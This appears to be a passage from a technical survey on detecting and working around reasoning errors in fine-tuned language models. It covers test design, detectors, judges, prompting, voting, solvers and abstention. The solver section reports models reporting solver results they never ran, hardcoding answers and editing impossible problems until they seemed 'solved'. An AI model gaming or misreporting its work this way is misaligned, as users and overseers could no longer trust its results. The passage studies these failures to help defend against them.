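For a tool that answers questions about sales tax, a typical question inside its domain is whether a shop with a certain turnover has to register. At the edge of the domain, the rule stays the same but the task changes. The client's file might have 200 invoices instead of five, or the model might have to extract the turnover from a contract before applying the rule. Outside the domain, a user might ask for the quickest way to hand in a form on a day when the tax office is closed.

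Each scenario needs two versions with different correct answers, such as one with turnover just above the registration threshold and one with turnover just below it. Good pairs are hard to write: when Li and colleagues audited 100 rewritten prompts from their first benchmark, only four stayed as close to the original wording as they later required for CORE-100. They also dropped some candidate scenarios because the supposed constraint was doubtful. For instance, many jewellers replace watch batteries, and household bleach can chlorinate a pool. A tester who overlooks such exceptions will count correct answers as errors.

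The questions should also be new. A program can generate new tax questions, but for everyday questions, people have to agree on the answers. Li and colleagues paid 22 trained raters $35 an hour to arrive at 100 scenarios.

Both models should answer each question several times, with the settings the product will use. It helps to record wrong answers, unreadable answers and missing chains of thought separately, because fine-tuning can cause any of them and the remedies differ.

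### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 300 independent questions of one kind without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

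The tests have to be independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but if the model makes the same mistakes every time, those answers count as only 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 10%. The two versions of a pair also count as one test, and 300 copies of one template with different names may count as little more than one.

The bound also applies only to the kind of question the testers sampled. Suppose 1% of users' questions depend on an unstated constraint and the model gets all of those wrong. A random sample of 300 user questions would contain about three of them, and one sample in 20 would contain none. A tester worried about unstated constraints should therefore write 300 questions that depend on them.

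With 300 scenarios for each of the three regions, two versions of each scenario, two models and five runs, the test produces 18,000 answers. This is practical if a program can mark them.

### Distance from the training data

Once the model is in use, a detector can check whether a question resembles the fine-tuning data before the model answers it. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. It compares the model's internal representation of the question, h, with the average representation of a group of training examples, μ:

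d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the training examples vary in each direction. A difference of 3 units adds only 0.09 to d² in a direction where the examples typically vary by 10 units, but 36 where they typically vary by half a unit. *ReMaD* (2026) explains that ordinary distance treats each group of examples as a sphere, while this measure allows for an elongated shape.

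Distance-based scores are very good at detecting text from an unfamiliar domain. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection, even with representations from a model that had only been pretrained. Predicting whether a generated answer is wrong is much harder. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier results of distance-based scores on text generation as "notably low".

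A company that has both the base model and the fine-tuned one can compare them directly, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Their score for a text x is a ratio of probabilities:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning makes text from the target domain more probable, so a high ratio suggests that x comes from outside that domain. Dividing one model's probability by the other's also cancels out the effect of features that make any text improbable, especially its length.

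Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a random text from outside the domain scores higher than a random one from inside it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on long newsgroup posts and tested them on single sentences from film reviews. The fine-tuned model's probability alone had an AUROC of about 0.01, because the model almost always gave the short sentences a higher probability than the posts. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.00.

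The ratio was less reliable for questions asked of specialised models. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a mathematics model, and law-chat, a legal model, both made from Llama 2. They applied the ratio to the question alone, to the model's answer alone, and to the answer conditional on the question.

| Model and outside questions | Question | Answer | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|
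| MetaMath, reading comprehension | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| MetaMath, yes-or-no questions | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| MetaMath, everyday physical tasks | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| law-chat, reading comprehension | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| law-chat, yes-or-no questions | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| law-chat, everyday physical tasks | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

*AUROC for telling outside questions from competition mathematics (MetaMath) or legal questions (law-chat), from Zhang and colleagues.*

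In four of the six tests, the question alone gave a score well below 0.5, worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to many questions being short and uninformative. The answers were more informative, because the models wrote odd ones outside their domain. Asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated that 30 of the 50 states, or 60%, have them, and gave 30 as its final answer.

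Only the ratio for the answer alone beat guessing in all six tests. The ratio for the answer given the question worked best for MetaMath but was almost always wrong for law-chat on everyday tasks. A developer therefore needs labelled questions from outside the domain to find out which ratio works.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs also can't find an error that depends on a small detail. Changing a couch to a lamp hardly changes the text, but it reverses the right answer. The edited puzzles are even harder to detect, because they closely resemble familiar text and would get a low distance score.

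### Token probability and stated confidence

Low probabilities for the tokens that a model writes can signal a doubtful answer. Perplexity summarises them for an answer of T tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | everything before it))

The perplexity would be 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well an error detector separates them. It is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one.

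*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tested how well perplexity separates correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions. With a small Llama model, the AUROC was only 0.63. The paper also adapted a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For each token, this method estimates how far the model's internal representation would have to move before a different token became the most probable, then averages these distances over the answer. A short distance means the choice was close. This method raised the AUROC to 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

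*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that small language models often skip the reasoning on multiple-choice questions and give a wrong answer with a probability above 0.999. No probability threshold can separate such answers from correct ones. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) also found confident errors in smaller models. It adds that low confidence is hard to interpret, since the question itself may be ambiguous.

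Some evidence suggests that token probabilities can help detect errors on unfamiliar reasoning tasks. *Absurd World* (2026) gave OpenAI and Google models puzzles set in worlds with altered rules. The models' wrong answers often had higher entropy than their correct ones, meaning the probability was spread over more tokens. But these results are averages for each model and set of rules, so many individual errors could still have low entropy.

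A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open models and found that stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64 on trivia and 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did much better on simple arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91.

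Test questions labelled before release can make these confidence scores more useful. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether an answer is right from existing confidence scores and the model's results on similar questions. The classifiers consistently beat the original scores. The method suits companies well because they need a labelled test set anyway. But if all the labelled questions come from the target domain, there may be none similar enough to a question from outside it for the classifiers to use.

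### Disagreement between samples

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The developer samples k answers to the same question, and a second, smaller model sorts them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is:

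H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

The semantic entropy of k sampled answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and log k if they all differ in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore divides it by log k to get a score between 0 and 1.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* works through an example in which a tiny Qwen model gave the answers D, A, B, D and C in five samples. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three answers 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, or 0.83 after dividing by the maximum. The right answer was B, but the model had answered D with a token probability above 0.999. At that probability, five samples would almost always all be D, so the two measurements probably used different settings.

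The main weakness of this approach is that it misses errors a model makes consistently, as the car-wash question shows. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models wrongly recommended walking in all ten runs. Their answers had an entropy of 0, the same as those of the five models that always chose driving. A disagreement detector would have flagged the 15 models whose answers varied and passed the other 38, including the 33 that were always wrong.

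Stronger models can be just as consistent in their errors. In the CORE-100 test, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 95% of the prompts correctly in all seven samples. Its accuracy over all answers was barely higher, so it must have been wrong almost every time on the remaining prompts. Comparing the samples for disagreement would have revealed very few of those errors.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found the same problem with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 compared with 0.060), but the scores overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. The paper concludes that semantic entropy detects uncertainty rather than error. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes a related objection. A model can give the same answer five times, which makes the entropy 0, whether it knows the subject well or has barely encountered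 it.

One way to detect reasoning errors is to compare answers from different models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a case in which one model wrote three programs that behaved identically and were all wrong. Other models usually made different mistakes, so pooling their answers exposed some of the errors that a single model repeated.

Comparing answers across models can reveal an error only if the models don't all share it, and most of them shared the error on the car-wash question. On Wunderlich's first call, 42 models wrongly chose walking and 11 chose driving. Three models picked at random from the 53 would all have chosen walking 49% of the time and driving less than 1% of the time, so agreement between them would have been a sign of error.

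An option that takes less compute is to fine-tune several adapters, which are small trained additions such as LoRA, on top of one base model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) scores an answer by the lowest probability any adapter gives it. If three adapters gave an answer probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, its score would be 0.30, whereas averaging would give 0.68 and hide the third adapter's disagreement. With Google's Gemma, this method was the best or joint best detector of errors on open-ended questions, and the best on corrupted inputs. With a Qwen model, another measure of disagreement between the same adapters did better on corrupted inputs. Ordinary semantic entropy performed close to chance on four-option questions.

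For a specialised product, disagreement between adapters may reveal errors introduced by fine-tuning better than errors inherited from the base model. The adapters will disagree when an error varies between training runs, but they may all repeat an error they inherited. No one seems to have tested this directly.

Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation needed for every reply. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small model to predict the spread of answers from the prompt alone. This avoids most of the extra computation, but it will still miss errors on which the samples agree.

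### Probes on internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can contain information that its answer doesn't show. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Using one requires access to the activations, which most commercial interfaces don't provide.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, μ_true, and for those it got wrong, μ_false. The difference between the averages gives a direction, w, and the score for a new question measures how far its activations h lie along that direction from the midpoint μ:

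w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)ᵀw / ‖w‖

The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier that received only the text of the question, converted to numbers.

| | Trivia | Cities | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on question text | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
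| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

*AUROC for predicting whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer correctly, from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The probe and the classifier learned only from trivia.*

The probe carried over to new factual subjects far better than the text classifier, which had probably learned which topics in the trivia set were hard. It also needed little data. Results were already robust with 160 labelled questions, and 2,560 were as good as the full set of more than 48,000. (The paper's text claims that the probe beat both alternatives on every new dataset except GSM8K. Its own table shows two more exceptions, including the arithmetic result here.)

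On GSM8K, every method performed close to chance for all six models. This result is more relevant to reasoning errors than the good results are, because GSM8K was the only dataset that requires several steps of reasoning. Adding more trivia questions didn't help. Probes did decently when trained and tested on the same dataset, so a developer could try training one on multi-step problems from the target domain. The probe would then need a new test outside that domain.

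A long chain of thought makes early prediction even harder, since the model may make or correct mistakes after the probe has made its prediction. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model reasoned at length. A more complex probe reached 0.76.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a piece of reasoning is valid. The probes were accurate on ordinary cases, but their accuracy fell to chance or below on cases the model had misjudged, where a detector is most valuable. This suggests that the probes tracked the model's own judgment of the reasoning, which is wrong in those cases.

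A probe can also achieve high accuracy by detecting an irrelevant feature of its data. The probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in format between the three types of task explained the whole result. A probe for errors could fail in the same way if, for example, most of the wrong answers in its training data came from one kind of document.

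### Verifiers and model judges

All the signals described so far come from the model that may have made the mistake. A verifier checks the answer itself. The most dependable kind is an ordinary program, such as the Lean checker for proofs. Many of the wrong Sudoku grids in the October tests repeated a digit, which a few lines of code would have caught. A program can also check part of an answer when it can't check all of it. For the tax tool, it could recalculate the totals and confirm that the dates are in order, though it couldn't check whether the model had chosen the right rule.

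Where a program can't check the answer, another language model can act as a judge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to help, arguing that generating valid answers is harder than classifying answers as valid or invalid. Claude Opus 5's behaviour on the steel beams fits this, because it rejected every impossible new design when asked only whether the design was feasible. But the theory compares the difficulty of two tasks and doesn't guarantee that a particular judge is good at either. The developer also has to know to ask about feasibility.

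The instructions given to a judge model can cause errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers with two sets of instructions. One set described the constraint the scenario tested, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. The other gave only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply.

With the neutral instructions, the judge graded all 480 answers correctly. With the constraint in its instructions, it still graded all 360 answers correctly where the constraint applied to the question. But it also enforced the constraint on the other 120 answers, which were to questions from which the researchers had removed the constraint. It rejected 95 of the 96 right answers in this group, along with all 24 wrong ones.

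The neutral judge only had to compare each response with the correct answer it was given, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could detect errors during deployment. The other judge's failure is more relevant to deployment, because a company might well give its monitor a checklist of known traps. A monitor told that cars have to be at the car wash could wrongly flag the correct answer to the gift card question. The developer should test any checklist on questions where its rules don't apply.

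A model that judges machine-written solutions well may do worse on human work, such as a client's own calculations. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that leading models struggle to judge mathematical solutions written by people. Errors in solutions by language models fell into tighter and more predictable groups than human errors.

### Reading the chain of thought

Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They propose two standards for reasoning: validity, meaning that each step follows from the previous ones, and faithfulness, meaning that the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer. A monitor can check validity by reading the steps, but can't establish faithfulness that way.

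In the study of impossible beams and spinning disks, a monitor that read the text perfectly could have caught up to 56 of the 74 wrong answers, either by spotting that a limit was exceeded or by noticing that the model had solved an altered problem. To catch the other 18, it would have had to check the limit independently.

Checking only the steps of a model's reasoning can miss a wrong final answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on logic problems that used unfamiliar names for the operators. On problems with seven levels of operators, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in all 31 it reasoned correctly but then declared the wrong answer. A judge that graded only the reasoning would have passed every one. Comparing the last step with the declared answer should catch this kind of error, and it takes very little computation.

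A missing chain of thought can also be a useful warning. For the Qwen3-8B model that often skipped its reasoning on school mathematics after fine-tuning on chemistry, flagging every reply without valid reasoning would have caught about 94% of the wrong answers, but it would also have flagged about 27% of the right ones. This method works only for models that normally write out their reasoning, and it catches only the errors they make when they skip it.

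### How many errors get past a detector

The same detector can leave very different error rates inside and outside the target domain. Suppose it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers when 5% are wrong, as might happen inside the domain, and when 40% are wrong, as might happen outside it.

| | 5% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 320 |
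| Wrong answers missed | 10 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Right answers passed | 855 | 540 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 12.9% |

*Results for 1,000 answers with a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of right answers.*

If w is the share of wrong answers, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of right answers that it flags, then:

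P(wrong | not flagged) = w(1 − r) / [w(1 − r) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Inside the domain, about 70% of the flags are false alarms, so staff may start to ignore them. Outside the domain, only 16% are false alarms, but an answer that passes the check is about 11 times as likely to be wrong as one that passes inside it.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the detector works equally well in both cases. Few of the detectors described here would catch 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, even on familiar questions. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, that performance corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The best AUROC from Liu and colleagues on common-sense questions, 0.69, corresponds to catching only about 28% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. With that detector, the share of wrong answers among those that pass would fall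 from 5% to 4.0% in the first case and from 40% to 34.8% in the second.

Combining detectors helps if they miss different errors. If two independent detectors each catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of right answers, flagging every answer that either one flags would miss 4% of errors and flag 19% of right answers. Token probability, stated confidence and disagreement between samples are unlikely to be independent, because all three depend on the same model's confidence. If a model gives high confidence to the answer that one should walk to the car wash, all three may miss the error. It is better to combine any of them with a program or a judge that works from the question and the answer. The developer can measure what the combination misses on the same out-of-domain questions used to test the model.

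## Working around the errors

A company that can't retrain its model, or whose model still makes errors after retraining, can work around the errors by rewording the prompt, using more computation on each answer, passing part of the work to other software, or controlling which answers reach users.

### Prompts

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested whether a prompt could fix the car-wash question, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The prompt used STAR, a method for answering interview questions, and had the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials with STAR and in none of 20 without it. When the prompt instead supplied facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, the model was right only six times.

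All 17 correct replies described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Writing down the goal turned the unstated constraint into text the model could use in its next steps.

In a follow-up that March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly all 100 times with the same short prompt. Jo then tested the prompt from a working product, an interview coach. That prompt contained the STAR steps among more than 60 lines of other instructions, and the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

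Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics" for pushing the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The main trials fit this explanation less well. In the condition where no reply was right, Jo's scoring program found no mention of the constraint in any of the 20 replies, so the reasoning didn't simply come too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score may be due more to the newer model than to the prompt.

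Li and colleagues tried three other prompts on the matched pairs of CORE-100. These instructed the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. The researchers tested each prompt on four models and had registered all 12 comparisons in advance. Selectivity improved reliably in only one, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score of 0.84 by 0.04. The estimated change in selectivity was negative in six of the 12.

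The results differ partly because Jo scored a single question on which driving is always right, while selectivity counts a prompt's effect on both versions of a question:

ΔS = ΔpA − ΔpR

When GPT-5.4 listed the necessary conditions, it chose the cautious option 0.4 percentage points more often where the constraint applied and 4.9 points more often where it didn't, so its selectivity fell. A fourth prompt, outside the 12 comparisons, had the model imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This prompt hardly changed DeepSeek R1's answers where the constraint applied, but it made the model needlessly cautious 31 points more often.

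The models in the CORE-100 test also had less room to improve, since they already answered 87% to 100% of the active questions correctly, while Sonnet 4.5 started from zero. The answer format may have mattered too. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand has to choose before it can follow the advice in the prompt. Jo suspects that this order ruined STAR's performance, so CORE-100 may understate how much such prompts can help. A fairer comparison would run STAR on matched pairs, with the answer at the end.

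For a product, the safest course is to test a prompt-based remedy inside the full prompt, on both versions of each question, and to repeat the test whenever someone adds an instruction. Song and colleagues note in their survey that biases often return when the context changes, even after a remedy has worked.

### Longer reasoning

Extended reasoning usually helped on the car-wash question, but more of it isn't always better. In an experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), a model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average chain of thought grew from 385 to about 1,100 tokens. When the researchers made the model continue to about 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 70.3%.

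*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 60 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 28.2% with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. In one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but changed it to 198 after double-checking.

Such reversals happen, but the study offers only weak evidence that they outweigh corrections, and it supports a plateau in accuracy more than a decline. The drop at the end amounts to about half a problem out of 60. The published counts of changed answers also conflict with the accuracy figures. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the counts show 43 changes from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, which should have lowered accuracy, but it rose from 53.8% to 54.9%.

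Irrelevant details are a clearer danger. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned longer, especially when a question contained several distractors. OpenAI's o-series models stayed almost perfect on the same questions. The short distance to the car wash is such a detail, so a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to find the constraint but also more ways to justify the wrong choice.

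These models are old, and newer ones may stop reasoning at a better point. Developers can check by running their own test questions at several reasoning settings. Zhou and colleagues found that more reasoning stopped helping after about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones, which suggests that one setting won't suit every question.

### Asking the model to check its answer

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried this with five models and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

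| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

*Percentage of all questions in each test, from Stav and colleagues.*

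For the logical formulas, the model had to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause held. Checking such an assignment is much easier than finding one, and Haiku fixed many errors without making any right answer wrong. On the expert questions, it abandoned more than three quarters of its right answers, but its score still rose. A model with so few right answers can improve its score even by switching answers almost at random. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare the review with a second attempt from scratch, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

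Models can also recover from mistakes that researchers insert into their chain of thought, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). But an inserted mistake is easier to spot than a systematic one, because the model wouldn't have made it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by another researcher named Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. This may be because strong models already avoid the errors that are easy to notice.

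A pointed question from someone else can lead a model to correct its error. When Sonnet 4.5, given no special prompt, recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo's question, however, depended on already knowing what was wrong.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, or self-consistency, takes the most common answer from several samples. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p. With five samples, the vote is right if at least three are:

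P(vote right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote is right about 68% of the time if p is 60%, but only about 32% of the time if p is 40%. When an error is already more likely than the right answer, voting therefore makes it even more likely.

Here p is the chance of a right answer on one particular question. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of voting. If a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, five votes raise the 90% to 99% but lower the 30% to 16%, so average accuracy drops from 60% to about 58%.

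Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this mixture in a small Qwen2.5 model on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions, but raised it enough on some of the others that the average rose from 34% to 37%. The model was small and had no reasoning training, so the 57% doesn't apply to frontier models.

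When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Althoubi (2026) measured how often wrong answers match in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same mathematics problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% of the time with it on.

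Reasoning therefore makes it harder for voting to correct an error, but it also leaves fewer errors. Across five tests, it cut the share of questions that most samples got wrong from 37% to 14%. Althoubi tried weighting each vote by the model's confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of model, test and weighting method reliably beat a plain vote.

Voting across different models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

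*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n correlated ones is worth, if γ is the correlation between any two of them:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Five voters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters, and a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten. The formula describes how much the vote varies, so even with a large effective number of voters, the majority can consistently choose the wrong answer.

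### Solvers and proof checkers

A program can take over the part of a problem that consists of calculation or search. The model translates the question into a formal language, the program solves it, and the model turns the result back into words. Suppose a technician asks:

"It's 9:30, and I have to get a 40-kilogram printer to a client by 10:00. The bike takes 15 minutes and the van 25. Which should I take?"

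The model might translate this as a choice of vehicle v, with t(bike) = 15 and t(van) = 25. It adds the constraint t(v) ≤ 30 and the objective of minimizing t(v). The solver returns the bike and can prove that this choice is best, because both vehicles meet the deadline and 15 is less than 25. A proof checker would accept that proof. The model then tells the technician to take the bike and arrive at 9:45.

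The translation left out the printer. Adding the constraint load(v) ≥ 40 would rule out the bike and make the van the answer, arriving at 9:55. Everything after the translation was correct, so checking the proof again can't reveal the mistake. It might help to have another person or model describe the formal version in words, without seeing the original. They would describe the fastest vehicle that arrives within 30 minutes, and the printer's absence would stand out. But whoever compares the descriptions still has to realise that the weight matters.

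Translation also fails often in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), a model with tools translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check that they meant the same as the original. The check rejected some faithful translations, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

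A translation can even hide a mistake by correcting it, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found that the formal version misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In several cases, the student's step didn't compile in Lean, so the system kept editing it until it did, and removed the student's error in the process. A tax assistant that did this could approve a client's faulty calculation.

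Solvers can be worth using even when they don't improve accuracy. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) gave an open model 77 problems such as seating plans and timetables. The model solved 98.7% of them by writing out its reasoning and 84.4% by translating them for a solver. The whole gap came from staff scheduling problems, where the model had to encode rules about how many people work each day and how often each person can work. It solved all of these with written reasoning and none with the solver.

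Fourteen of the problems were impossible. The model invented solutions to three of them when it answered directly, but to none when it wrote out its reasoning or used the solver. Sarkar therefore values the solver for its proofs and for not making up answers.

That second benefit depends on how the system handles failure. When a solver finds no solution, the system can ask the model to revise its translation, but a weaker model in the study kept editing until it had "solved" 79% of the impossible problems. Sarkar reduced this to 7% by showing the model the smallest set of its constraints that couldn't all hold. For example, a roster may need someone on Friday when every worker has already reached their limit. The model can then check whether it misread one of those rules or the roster is impossible. But this repair starts only when the solver finds no solution, so it wouldn't prompt the model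 to recheck the printer problem, which has one.

Better tools reduce the remaining errors but don't eliminate them. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex write programs for 100 kinds of search problem. Of the solutions it returned, 81.2% were correct when it wrote the search itself in Python, compared with 89.3% when it only described the problem for an established solver. Asking for a faster program could reduce accuracy. With the same solver, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct solutions fell from 83.9% to 67.8%, and an audit of such failures found that models had added unverified limits on the search.

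The model may also bypass the solver. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes programs that just print an answer the model had already reached in its chain of thought. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models reported a solver's results without having run the code. The product should therefore run the program itself and read the output. Changing an input number is a simple way to expose an answer written into the code.

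These limits matter for specialised products because many use small models. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 8.0% when using solvers, compared with 92.1% for GPT-4o. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found solvers most useful for problems that need repeated backtracking, while a written chain of thought did better on problems with implicit reasoning. The car-wash question requires implicit reasoning.

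### Limiting scope and routing

A company can avoid many out-of-domain questions by restricting what users can enter. A sales-tax tool, for example, could replace its text box with fields for country, turnover and date, so that users couldn't ask about unrelated topics. This makes the product much less flexible, and it doesn't help with difficult cases that fit the fields.

Alternatively, the tool can keep its text box and route unfamiliar questions to a general model. In the tool-planning experiment, sending all 100 general questions to the base Gemma model instead of the fine-tuned one would raise the score from 67 to 84. However, the 12 errors that both models make would remain, and the four that fine-tuning fixed would return. A different general model might avoid these errors.

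A router that recognised only 80 of the 100 questions as unfamiliar, regardless of their difficulty, would bring the expected score to about 81. In practice, it will miss the questions that most resemble the fine-tuning data. It also has to decide from the question alone, before the product answers.

### Abstention

A product can also withhold doubtful answers. Withholding more of them reduces coverage, the share of questions the product answers, but should also lower the error rate among the rest, by an amount that depends on the error detector. For example, a product might have 1,000 out-of-domain answers, 40% of them wrong, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.69, the best figure Liu and colleagues reported for common-sense questions.

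| Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Coverage | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 28% | 83% | 35% |
| 30% | 57% | 59% | 29% |
| 50% | 76% | 40% | 24% |
| 70% | 89% | 22% | 20% |

*Calculated on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread.*

The product would have to refuse more than three quarters of the questions to halve the error rate. Combining several signals may not improve this trade-off much outside the domain. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on mathematics problems, and it did not improve results on the other tests.

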